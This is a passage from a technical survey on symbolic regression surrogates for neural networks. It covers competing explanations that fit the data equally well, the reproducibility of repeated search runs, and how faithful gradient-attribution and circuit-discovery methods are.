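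A committee can still miss behavior that none of its members predicts. If the controller's output jumped sharply between x = 1.4 and x = 1.6, all three formulas would miss it, and their close agreement there would lead the search to query other inputs. A few random queries reduce this risk. With people or animals, each query requires a new experiment, and taking part in it may change how they behave later.

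### Reporting a set or a distribution

When further tests are impossible, a researcher can report all the remaining explanations. The statistician Leo Breiman called cases where several explanations fit about equally well the Rashomon effect, after the film in which several people give contradictory accounts of one crime. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) quotes his observation that "there is often a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same error rate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines a Rashomon set as the models whose training loss is below a chosen threshold.

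With a threshold of 0.01, the set for the controller includes all three formulas in the table. Their outputs are all close to x² + x between −1 and 2, but differ by almost 50 at x = 10. PySR's Pareto front keeps only the best formula at each complexity, so it is not a Rashomon set. A five-node formula with a loss of 0.0076 would not appear beside x·x + x, even if its predictions elsewhere were very different.

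A probability distribution goes further and states how plausible each candidate is. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, derive such probabilities from Bayes' theorem. For two formulas A and B fitted to N points with normally distributed errors, their approximation gives

P(A) / P(B) ≈ (prior of A / prior of B) · (loss of B / loss of A)^(N/2) · N^((k_B − k_A)/2)

where P is the probability after seeing the data, the prior is the probability before seeing it, and k is the number of fitted constants. Let A be x·(1.055x + 0.927), with two constants, and B be x·x + x, with none. The ratio of losses contributes a factor of about 13.4, and the extra constants divide it by 4. A is therefore about 3.4 times as probable as B if their priors are equal. Someone whose prior favored the shorter formula by more than 3.4 to 1 would reach the opposite conclusion. The approximation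 is rough for four points, but it shows how much the prior matters when data are scarce.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo base their prior on how often each operator occurs in a collection of mathematical formulas. This prior makes sense for laws of nature that resemble known ones, but there is less reason to expect a trained network to resemble known formulas. They also report that above a certain noise level, no method can identify the true formula from the data. Close to that level, very different formulas become about equally plausible, which they say is common in real datasets.

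*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to programs. Its method, ModelSMC, maintains a population of weighted programs. It repeatedly copies programs with high weights, has a language model revise some of them, and computes new weights from how probable the observed data are under each program. It averages this probability over the program's possible parameter values instead of using only the best ones. A program that gives the data a probability of 0.3 across its whole parameter range therefore receives more weight than one that gives 0.9 in a tenth of its range and zero elsewhere, which averages 0.09.

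In one experiment, ModelSMC searched for improvements to a standard model of a neuron's electrical activity, using recordings from ten real cells. It consistently favored programs that added a slow potassium current. Several choices of a second current remained plausible, so the data supported the slow current without settling the rest of the mechanism. A search that returned only its best program would not have shown that the second current was less certain than the first.

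A version that revised one program at a time found better-fitting programs than the population did on all three of Wahl and colleagues' tasks, although they describe the results as comparable. The case for ModelSMC therefore rests on how it distributes weight across programs, which depends on what the language model writes. A mechanism that the model never writes gets no weight, however well it would fit. In an experiment on kidney function, almost all the weight went to programs close to a mechanism published in 2022. Wahl and colleagues infer that the data ruled out other broad classes of explanation, but the published mechanism may also have been in the language model's training data, and the model may have written few serious rivals.

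### Planting a known answer

Researchers can measure how often a search finds the right explanation by giving it a target whose rule they already know. LeGris and colleagues created 148 ARC errors by making known changes to correct programs. With up to three line edits, their method reproduced all but one of the resulting grids. It found the exact program that had produced the grid in only about two-thirds of cases, so a program that reproduces an answer can still be the wrong explanation.

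When several explanations fit equally well, it is harder to identify the cause of an error. LeGris and colleagues had a language model sort programs into types of error, such as choosing the wrong property of an object or leaving out a step. The model identified the correct type for 85 percent of the planted programs when it saw them directly, but for only 76 percent when it saw the programs that the search had found instead. The researchers attribute most of the drop to equivalent programs that express the error in another way. For example, a program can leave the center of a square unchanged by coloring only the surrounding background or by omitting the step that fills the center.

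A recovery test doesn't check the parts of a method that it leaves out. Wahl and colleagues tested ModelSMC on a list of 20 candidate models, one of which had generated the data. They drew models from the list at random instead of having the language model write them, and the correct one came to dominate the population. This shows that the weighting works when the right model is available, but it doesn't show that the language model would have written that model.

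### Ruling out impossible programs

Another way to narrow the candidates is to reject those that could not describe the target, however well they fit. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) adds such checks to an evolutionary search for models of human choices. Its system, DisCo, rejects programs that give random predictions, use the choice they are supposed to predict, or depend on later trials. It tests for the last problem by corrupting the data from later trials and checking whether the current prediction changes. DisCo also looks for parameters that rise and fall together across people, like the scale of rewards and b in the rat example, and has a language model simplify the program.

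Good fit alone did not exclude the invalid programs. In one set of runs on a planning task, where lower scores are better, the selected models averaged 221 with both kinds of check and 158 without them. But without the checks, 17.8 percent of the accepted candidates gave random predictions and 2.5 percent used the choice they were supposed to predict. The scores also varied much more between runs. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the violations may have made the scores look better than they should.

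These checks cannot show which of two plausible accounts is right. In a learning task, people chose among three options, and the best option changed every 15 trials. The standard model explains differences between people with separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes. DisCo's model instead uses one learning rate and assumes that people gradually forget the options they do not choose. It fits somewhat better and makes a distinct prediction: the longer people have gone without choosing an option, the more slowly they should return to it once it becomes the best. Varying this interval in an experiment could test the forgetting account more directly than another comparison of fit.

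### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

A common response to non-identifiability is to choose the simplest explanation. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), for example, uses complexity to choose between formulas with similar R². This is reasonable because long formulas are so numerous that some will fit almost any data by accident, while a short formula that fits many points is less likely to do so by chance. Simplicity is also a sensible reason to prefer x·x + x, which has five nodes, to the version with the added k term, which has 21.

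However, the simplest formula may depend on the primitive set the researcher allows. Suppose a researcher queries another controller at −1, 0 and 1, and it returns 1, 0 and 1. With addition and multiplication, the shortest exact formula is x·x, which has three nodes. If the researcher also allows the absolute value, the shortest is abs(x), which has two. Both formulas fit the data, but at x = 3 the first predicts 9 and the second predicts 3. Repeating a search with another reasonable primitive set would reveal such cases, and the researcher could then use a new query to choose between the formulas.

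The selection rule can also choose a formula that is more complicated than necessary. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo generated data from a constant, 31, plus noise. PySR's default settings selected a more complicated formula at every sample size and noise level they tried. PySR's score is based on how much a formula improves on a smaller one, so it can't favor a constant, which is the smallest possible formula.

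### The same problem inside a network

Explanations of a network's internal parts may not be unique either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons, which made it small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found 85 circuits (parts of the network that can do the task alone) with perfect accuracy. They then found an average of about 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

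They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent each one's intermediate results. To test a match, they changed the neurons' activity and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different matches in total. Intervention is a stricter test than comparing outputs, but here it still left more than one explanation.

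The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not narrow them to one. These totals count the same algorithm in different neurons as separate explanations, so many may be minor variants, but the success of two different algorithms is harder to dismiss on those grounds.

Méloux and colleagues point out that the uniqueness of an explanation may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. Physicists likewise use the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to know which steps the network actually takes.

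In larger models, different circuits can do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to continue a repeated sequence. The circuits varied with how common the words were, and even between repeated extractions under the same conditions. But circuits extracted using rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections that most conditions shared recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules.

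Other studies have found more serious ambiguity. The circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models answering ordinary questions. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

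## Whether a second run finds the same explanation

Even when one formula is clearly the best, one run of the search may find it while another stops at a worse one. A researcher who runs the search only once can't tell which has happened. Repeating the search can expose such failures, but it can't show which formula is correct when several fit equally well.

What a repetition shows depends on what the researcher changes.

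| What the researcher changes | What it means if the formula stays the same |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same seed, data and software) | Other people can check the reported result |
| The seed, which determines the search's random choices | The formula does not depend on the luck of one run |
| The inputs sampled from the target | The formula does not depend on one sample |
| The target, by training the network again | The formula describes something that training produces regularly |

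Even repeating a run exactly can be difficult. PySR guarantees the same result only if the user fixes the seed, turns on a deterministic setting and gives up parallel computation. Poorly maintained software can also make a run hard to repeat. Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) compared 25 symbolic regression programs in *Call for Action*. They had to fix bugs in most of them and found that few still had active maintainers.

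Retraining the target network, unlike changing the search's seed, can change what the search has to explain. Two networks trained on the same data can learn different internal quantities, as the graph networks did when they mixed the components of a force in different ways. Searches on the two networks could then return different formulas that are both right. A researcher should therefore first try several seeds on one fixed network, where any disagreement comes from the search.

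Drawing new data can change which equation a search finds, even when the data have no noise. In *ERBench*, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) tested PySR on 40 physics equations, drawing five datasets of each size. PySR recovered 96.5 percent of the equations from five points per input dimension and all of them from 80. The interval from which points were drawn also affected how often two search programs recovered exp(x) − x³ from 100 points.

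### Why runs differ

Each seed gives the search different random starting formulas, and a good early formula can spread quickly. In a PySR population of 27, the best formula enters an average of 15 of every 27 tournaments and wins 98 percent of those. Leaving aside PySR's adjustment for size, it is therefore the parent of more than half of the new formulas. Its descendants may soon fill the population, and useful parts that existed only in other formulas are then lost. PySR reduces this risk by keeping separate populations.

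Parallel computation adds variation even when the seed stays the same. The populations finish their rounds in an order that depends on how busy the processors are. If a formula migrates to another population slightly earlier in one run than in another run, it can become a parent there before a rival does, and the two runs then diverge.

A search can miss the right structure if it fits the constants poorly. Suppose a network computes sin(3x) for x between 0 and 10, and the search proposes sin(cx). A fit that steadily lowers the error reaches c = 3 only if it starts within about 0.45 of 3. From most other starting points, it stops at a wrong frequency, where the formula has a larger error than the constant 0. If the starting values were spread evenly between 0 and 10, only about 9 percent of fits would succeed. One run might therefore keep this structure while another discards it.

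A search can also spend much of its time on formulas it has already tried in another form. This leaves fewer evaluations for new formulas, so the result depends more on which ones the run happens to reach. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) proposes using equality graphs to avoid evaluating the same function twice.

### What NP-hardness does not imply

Virgolin and Pissis proved that symbolic regression is NP-hard by showing that it can encode a puzzle known to be hard. The puzzle is to decide whether some combination of whole numbers from a given list, with repeats allowed, adds up to a target. For example, 6, 9 and 20 can make 44 (6 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 20) but not 43.

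To turn this into symbolic regression, take a dataset with a single row, in which x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9, x₃ = 20 and y = 44, and allow only addition. The formula x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₃ then has zero loss. If y were 43, no formula would have zero loss. An algorithm that always found the best formula quickly could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly. Virgolin and Pissis also showed that the problem remains hard when constants are allowed. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, also concluded that symbolic regression is NP-hard, starting from a problem about finding low-weight trees in a network.

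These proofs show that some cases are hard and that the difficulty can grow very quickly with the size of the problem, but not that a typical case is hard. If the researcher limits formulas to ten nodes and one input, a computer can try every structure. NP-hardness also does not explain why two runs disagree, since a program without random choices could miss the best formula and return the same wrong answer every time.

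### Checking the search against every short formula

*Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) introduced a method that generates every formula up to a size limit, groups equivalent ones and fits the constants of each distinct formula. Its first version handled formulas with one input and up to ten nodes. Random choices affect only the fitting of constants, so a second run should give the same answer if the fitting works well. *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* (2021) describes this kind of approach as searching all of a limited space of formulas, while genetic programming searches only part of a nearly complete space.

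The size limit is a serious restriction. When *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023) applied the method to theories of the early universe, the practical limit was eight or nine nodes.

Within these limits, enumeration can show what genetic programming misses. *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2024) enumerated formulas for two real datasets, one on the flow of water through rough pipes and one on the motion of galaxies. There were 80,407 distinct formulas with up to ten nodes and 1,083,803 with up to twelve. The researchers then ran a simple genetic programming system 50 times on each dataset at each size limit, and tested Operon, a more advanced program, on the pipe data. The table gives the mean squared error on the pipe data, multiplied by 1,000.

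| Node limit | Best possible | Simple system, best run | Simple system, average | Operon, best run | Operon, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.70 | 4.80 | 7.56 | 2.86 | 8.57 |
| 12 | 1.46 | 2.01 | 5.39 | 1.68 | 2.51 |
| 20 | Unknown | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.24 | 1.28 |

Neither program ever found the best formula at the two smaller limits. The failure at ten nodes is more surprising than the one at twelve. Each run of the simple system evaluated about 25,000 formulas. A random search that tried that many without repeats would have a 31 percent chance of finding any particular ten-node formula, so 50 such searches would almost certainly find it. At twelve nodes, the chance per search would be only 2.3 percent, and 50 searches could easily miss it.

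Repetition explains much of the failure. Only 10 to 20 percent of the formulas a run evaluated were distinct after simplification. At the two smaller limits on the pipe data, about half of the formulas in a typical generation were complicated ways of writing a constant. Overall, genetic programming had to visit roughly ten times as many formulas as the random search to be equally successful.

This comparison favors the random search because it started from a list of formulas without duplicates and with carefully fitted constants. Kronberger and colleagues tried up to 340 starting points for each formula, which took about five days on 320 processor cores for the galaxy data. Genetic programming fitted each formula once, in at most ten steps, and was faster when the researchers counted every calculation. Some genetic programming runs may have tried the best structure and rejected it because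 its constants were poor. The researchers leave open whether revisiting equivalent formulas helps the search reach better ones later.

On the galaxy data, the runs scored almost equally well but all missed the best formula, so agreement between runs is not evidence of success. At the ten-node limit, the 50 runs ended with an average log-likelihood of 999.2, where higher is better, and a standard deviation of only 0.2. The best possible formula reached 1002.3, which makes the data about 22 times as probable as a typical run's formula does.

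On the pipe data, raising the length limit to 20 nodes and using a larger population made the average run almost as good as the best one. Some of the resulting formulas could be shortened to twelve nodes or fewer. These were often better than the formulas from the twelve-node search, but the best formula of that length was still not among them. The study covers only formulas of one variable, so the same proportions may not hold for larger problems.

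### How often programs recover a known formula

Enumeration is impractical for larger problems, so researchers use benchmarks in which they know the formula that generated the data. *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021) introduced SRBench, which compared 14 symbolic regression methods and seven other machine learning methods on 252 problems. For problems with a known formula, it measured exact recovery at several levels of noise. Each method ran ten times on each dataset, but the seed and the split into training and test data changed together, so readers can't tell from the results how much of the variation came from the search and how much from the split.

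Imai Aldeia and colleagues cut the 2025 edition of *SRBench* to 24 datasets and raised the number of runs to 30. Cava Lab's *SRBench* page lists this edition as the current one. No method was best on every dataset. On twelve datasets from science, only one method recovered a known physical law, Henrietta Leavitt's relation between the brightness of certain stars and their pulsation period.

Accurate formulas were much more common than correct ones. For the orbits of six planets, the formula closest to Kepler's law in size and accuracy was

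period = 1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

where a is the size of the orbit and both quantities are in standardized units. Its R² rounds to 1.00, but it levels off at 2.76 for large orbits, while the true period keeps growing. Standardizing the data may have contributed to the failure, because Kepler's power law becomes longer when written in the new units. A straight-line relation like Leavitt's remains a straight line.

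The main accuracy plots in this edition use the best of the 30 runs on each dataset, which Imai Aldeia and colleagues describe as an optimistic perspective. For example, a program that finds the right formula in 10 percent of runs has about a 96 percent chance of finding it at least once in 30 runs, but someone who runs it once has only a 10 percent chance.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested programs with their default settings on 1,000 formulas hidden from the programs. Over five runs, PySR recovered an average of 29 percent, with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The older program gplearn recovered 5 percent, and Operon and two neural methods recovered essentially none. These figures don't show whether PySR recovered the same formulas each time. If every formula had an independent 29 percent chance of being recovered in each run, only about 8 percent of the formulas would be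 recovered in both of two runs.

A separate test on physics equations suggests that the chance of recovering an equation varies greatly with its size. PySR recovered nearly all equations with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13. Recovery also fell steadily as noise increased. Runs with different seeds are therefore likely to find the same formula when it is very short, but may often find different ones when it is of intermediate length.

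*Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) repeats a warning from earlier work that benchmarks can lose their value as researchers tune programs to them. Benchmarks also take a lot of computing time. The 2025 edition of SRBench would take almost two years on a single processor core. *SymbolicArena* (2026) selects 50 tasks from a collection of 664 and checks how well the smaller set preserves the differences between algorithms. Using fewer tasks would leave more computing time for repeated runs.

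### Repeating a language-model search

Researchers can't repeat a search that relies on a closed language model if the company changes or withdraws the model, even with the original prompts and seeds. DataDIVER, for example, relied on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Researchers can still run the programs the search produced and test them on new data. Saving every prompt, candidate and score would also let others check how the search selected its final program. Using an open model that researchers can store avoids the problem of withdrawal, although its outputs may still vary from run to run.

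Cost often limits how many times researchers repeat these searches. AgenticEvolve recovered 11 of 12 equations with its own experiments and six without them, but each version ran only once per problem. A method with a 70 percent chance of recovering each equation would recover at least 11 in about 8 percent of such tests and six or fewer in about 12 percent. The difference between the two versions is therefore suggestive, but repeated runs would give a much firmer estimate. Researchers who run a method several times should report every run, because the best of a few is a poor predictor of the next. They should also report how many tokens each run used, as the token-matched comparison of evolution and refinement did.

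Runs with different seeds can agree on a wrong explanation if the language model writes an equation it memorized from its training data. For example, a language model asked to explain a network trained on planetary orbits may write Newton's law of gravitation in every run, even if the network uses some other rule.

LLM-SRBench, a 2025 benchmark, uses new and altered equations that language models are less likely to have seen. *SymbolicArena* lists 240 tasks for it. Kahlmeyer and colleagues instead keep their test formulas secret and release only inputs and outputs. Their website shuffles the problems and the order of the variables for each request and returns only average scores, which makes it harder to work out the answers by submitting repeatedly.

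Researchers can test whether a search aimed at a trained network relies on memorized laws by training another network on an invented rule and giving the variables neutral names. If the search recovers familiar laws but not invented ones of similar length, it is probably relying on memorized laws.

### A protocol for repeated runs

The following steps would let readers judge how much a published formula depends on one run.

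1. **Fix the procedure.** Before starting, choose the primitive set, the computing budget and the rule for selecting a formula. Save the data, the trained target and the exact software versions.

2. **Run at least ten seeds on the same target and data, and 30 if possible.** If all ten runs return the same formula, one can be 95 percent confident that the search finds it at least 74 percent of the time. With 30 out of 30, the figure rises to 90 percent. More seeds also help to reveal rare successes, since a formula that one run in ten finds has only a 65 percent chance of appearing in ten runs.

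3. **Check short formulas by enumeration where possible.** This is practical for a target with one input and a limit of about ten nodes. It can reveal a better formula that every seed missed.

4. **Simplify the formulas, then compare their predictions.** One measure of similarity, the Jaccard index, divides the number of subexpressions that two formulas share by the number of different subexpressions in both. For x·x + x and x·(x + 1), it is only 1/6, although they are the same function. Simplification software can also miss such matches, so evaluate both formulas on about 1,000 new inputs. Kahlmeyer and colleagues count two formulas as equivalent if they differ by a constant offset or factor. That is too lenient for a surrogate, because a controller whose torque is always twice as large behaves differently.

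5. **Count how often each term appears.** Suppose six of ten runs on the example controller return x·x + x, three return x·(1.055x + 0.927) and one returns 0.05x³ + x² + 0.85x. After expansion, all ten contain x² and x with similar coefficients, but only one contains x³. The cubic term needs further testing before anyone uses it to explain the controller.

6. **Hold out a whole region of inputs, as well as random points.** Kahlmeyer and colleagues fitted a polynomial to the first 35 minutes of an object's cooling. It was accurate there but later predicted temperatures below that of the room. Random test points from the first 35 minutes would not have revealed the error.

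7. **Repeat the search with new samples, then with retrained targets.** Use several seeds each time, and report the two sets of results separately. If the formula changes only after retraining, compare the networks' outputs to see whether the networks themselves behave differently.

8. **Publish the whole Pareto front from every run.** Include runs that failed, and state how many runs found each formula. Define accuracy and complexity exactly, because, as *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) points out, changing either definition can change which formulas are on the front.

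## Faithfulness compared with gradient-based methods

Two runs of an evolutionary search may return different formulas for the same network, whereas computing the network's gradients for a given input always gives the same numbers. Gradients also come from the network's own calculations, while an evolved surrogate only has to match the outputs. A reader can still draw wrong conclusions from correct gradients, so both kinds of explanation need testing.

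### How gradient methods compute importance

Let f be a network's output and x₁, x₂ and so on its inputs. The plain gradient gives input j the score

∂f/∂xⱼ

which is the rate at which the output changes when xⱼ changes slightly.

Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the distance from a baseline x′, a reference input that is often zero:

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∂f/∂xⱼ

The result estimates how much the output would fall if xⱼ returned to its baseline, assuming the slope stays constant.

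Integrated gradients replaces that single slope with the average slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, write it as

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

These scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that researchers call completeness.

Attribution patching scores a network's internal components. The exact test is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a component's activation a (the value it computes) with the activation a′ from a run on another input. The researcher then records the change in some output measure M, such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. This needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates the change as

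(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

and a single backward pass through the network supplies the derivatives for all components at once.

### A product and its scores

Suppose f = x₁x₂, the input is (2, 3) and the baseline is zero. On the line from the baseline to the input, x₁ = 2α and x₂ = 3α, with α going from 0 to 1, so the derivative with respect to x₁ is 3α. The average derivative along the line is 1.5, and multiplying it by the change in x₁, which is 2, gives x₁ a score of 3.

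| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | 2 | – |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The integrated gradients scores add up to the output, 6, but a reader can't tell from them that the network multiplies its inputs, because the function 1.5x₁ + x₂ has the same scores at this point. A reader who treats the scores as separate contributions will expect an output of 3 when x₁ is set to 0, but the product gives 0.

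Gradient times input gets this case right, since 6 − 6 = 0. But if both inputs are set to zero, subtracting both scores gives −6 instead of 0. Second derivatives can detect that two inputs interact, but a network with 10,000 inputs has about 50 million pairs to check.

The formula x₁x₂ gives the correct answer in every case. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) presents symbolic regression on trained models as an alternative to importance scores because of this kind of advantage. It cites Cynthia Rudin's argument that such scores show which parts of the input a model uses but often not how the model works.

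### How each kind of explanation fails

A gradient describes how a function behaves only near one input, so it can mislead when a network saturates and its output stops responding to that input. Suppose f is the smaller of x and 1, and x is 3. The gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, yet setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients gives the correct score of 1, because it multiplies the average gradient between 0 and 3, which is 1/3, by the change in x, which is 3.

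A surrogate covers a whole range of inputs, and a researcher can run it to get a prediction for any of them. It can still match the outputs by a different route, and it may have the wrong slopes even where its outputs look right. Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili (2023), in *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions*, provide an example. Their method evolves a network of simple functions and tunes each function by gradient descent. For the known target e^(−3x₀ + x₁), it found

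0.854 · exp(−2.438 sin(1.371x₀ − 0.0318) + 0.684x₁ / (0.016x₁² + 0.204x₁ + 0.426))

Abroshan and colleagues report an R² of 0.996 and conclude that the method correctly identified the exponential form. The surrogate's outer function is an exponential, but the sine inside it behaves differently from the target's −3x₀. At x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 0, the target's slope with respect to x₀ is −0.149 and the surrogate's is −0.061. The surrogate starts to rise beyond x₀ = 1.17 while the target keeps falling, and at x₀ = 2 the surrogate's output is more than 100 times too large. The target's gradient would have given the correct slope at all these points.

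A surrogate can also agree closely with a network but miss the part of its behavior that matters most. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted linear surrogates to trained networks and measured how closely they matched. Some matched closely but missed what made the network more accurate than simpler models, and several did much worse on the task than linear models trained directly on the data. If a bank uses a network because it handles a few unusual cases well, a surrogate that doesn't capture those cases will not explain the network's advantage.

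LIME has both weaknesses because it fits a surrogate, and only near one input. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that a LIME explanation may be faithful to this surrogate without being faithful to the original model. The same is true of SLIME's evolved formulas.

### Correcting attribution patching

When attribution patching errs, the cause is that the output measure does not change in a straight line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand the error as

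error ≈ ½ · δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in activation, a′ − a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. Suppose M = a² and a rises from 1 to 3. The gradient is 2, so attribution patching predicts an increase of 4. The actual increase is 8. Since the second derivative is 2, the correction is ½ · 2 · 2² = 4, which makes the prediction exact.

Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate and call the result a reliability score. The score is 1 in this example, so the error may be as large as the estimate itself. A researcher can estimate every component's effect with little computation, then use more only on the components with high scores.

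Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of a component's own activation function is not a usable substitute for the curvature of the whole network. Across three families of models, the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on local curvature produced errors above 750 percent. The output's response to a component therefore depends heavily on what later layers do with its activation.

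For large changes, the method splits the path from a to a′ into several steps and corrects each one. With five steps, it reduced the error by up to 82 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. At this scale, integrated gradients would take about 25 days per task on one graphics card. Splitting the path also helps with saturation, where the first and second derivatives may both be zero at the starting point.

### Attribution graphs

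In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace a chain of influences through a language model as it responds to one prompt. They first train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, built from features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Then, for the chosen prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed and multiply each active feature's activation by a derivative to compute how much it contributes directly to later features.

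In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph linked features for Dallas to features for Texas, and the Texas features to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento, which supports the idea that it identifies the state as an intermediate step.

An attribution graph is partly a surrogate for the original model. The researchers hold the nonlinear parts fixed, so the derivatives give the exact direct effects within the substitute model. The graph can still be wrong about the original model, which may reach the same output in another way. It also covers only one prompt, so it does not give a general rule like the ones symbolic regression is used to find.

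### Randomized networks and an impossibility theorem

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a simple check for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels estimated to be important to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced. Plain gradients passed this check, but guided backpropagation, which blocks negative signals during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed when the higher layers were random. Those maps looked convincing mainly because they traced the edges in the picture.

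A researcher can apply the same test to surrogates by randomizing the weights, repeating the search, and checking whether the formula changes. A search that fits outputs should normally pass, since the outputs change too. A language model that writes a familiar law regardless of the data would fail. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map or formula can depend on the trained weights and still describe them badly.

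In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues published a theorem that sets a more general limit. According to the summary in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), any method that is both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients or SHAP, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to changes around an input. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model.

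Integrated gradients can give the same score to functions that respond differently to a small change in the input. For example, x and 3x − x² both equal 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2, so with a baseline of zero, both get a score of 2 at x = 2. Yet a small increase in x from 2 raises the first function and lowers the second. The plain gradient distinguishes them, with slopes of 1 and −1, but it is not complete, meaning that its scores need not add up to the change in output from the baseline.

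The theorem implies that completeness does not guarantee faithfulness. However, it concerns what can happen across a broad class of models, so it does not imply that integrated gradients usually fails on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend methods that directly optimize the task the explanation is for, and researchers can use recent benchmarks to compare methods on such tasks.

### Benchmarks for circuits

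Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark for methods that look for circuits in language models. One of its tasks is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Each method ranks the model's components or the connections between them. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones as the circuit and replaces the activations of the rest with those from a counterfactual input, such as a sentence with different names. The circuit's score is

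faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m measures the preference for the original answer over the counterfactual one, and "empty" means that every component has been replaced. If m is 4 for the full model, −2 for the empty circuit and 2.5 for the circuit, faithfulness is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

Mueller and colleagues calculate this ratio for circuits containing 0.1 to 100 percent of the model and summarize it in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it is lower for circuits that behave like the full model, including its tendency to give wrong answers. CMD is closer to what faithfulness means when the goal is to explain a network.

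The table gives CMD, where lower is better, for three combinations of task and model. The last column shows how well each method separates a known circuit's connections from the others in a model that the researchers trained to contain that circuit. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
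| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.74 |

The two attribution patching methods use gradients directly, and the learned mask is trained with them. All three did far better than chance. Integrated gradients, applied along a path between the two inputs, performed best on average across the benchmark.

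Activation patching did surprisingly badly on three of the four tests where it was practical to run, although it measures each connection's effect exactly. On one of the three, a set of simple multiple-choice questions for Qwen-2.5 (not in the table), its CMD was 0.36, compared with 0.07 for attribution patching. Part of the reason may be that Mueller and colleagues ran activation patching on fewer examples because it is slow. It also changes one connection at a time, so it can miss what happens when many change together. Its measurements may therefore be a poor guide to which parts a network needs, even if each one is exact.

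By September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution, a learned mask from Arora and colleagues, led MIB's public ranking. The method gives every component a score. At each training step, it draws a random circuit size, partly replaces the activations of low-scoring components, and uses gradient descent to adjust the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Arora and colleagues prove that the first gradient is equivalent to a form of gradient times input. After one training step, the expected scores are equivalent to a form of integrated gradients. Further training lets the method account for components that matter only in combination.

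Its average CPR on the benchmark's private test set was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would score about 1, so the higher score does not mean that its circuits resemble the model more closely. They favored the right answer much more strongly than the full model did, presumably because they left out components that reduce this preference.

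Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it, so they add a measure, compactness, that gives more weight to small circuits and counts how often the circuit still prefers the original answer. Compactness corrects both problems, but it also rewards performance rather than similarity to the model.

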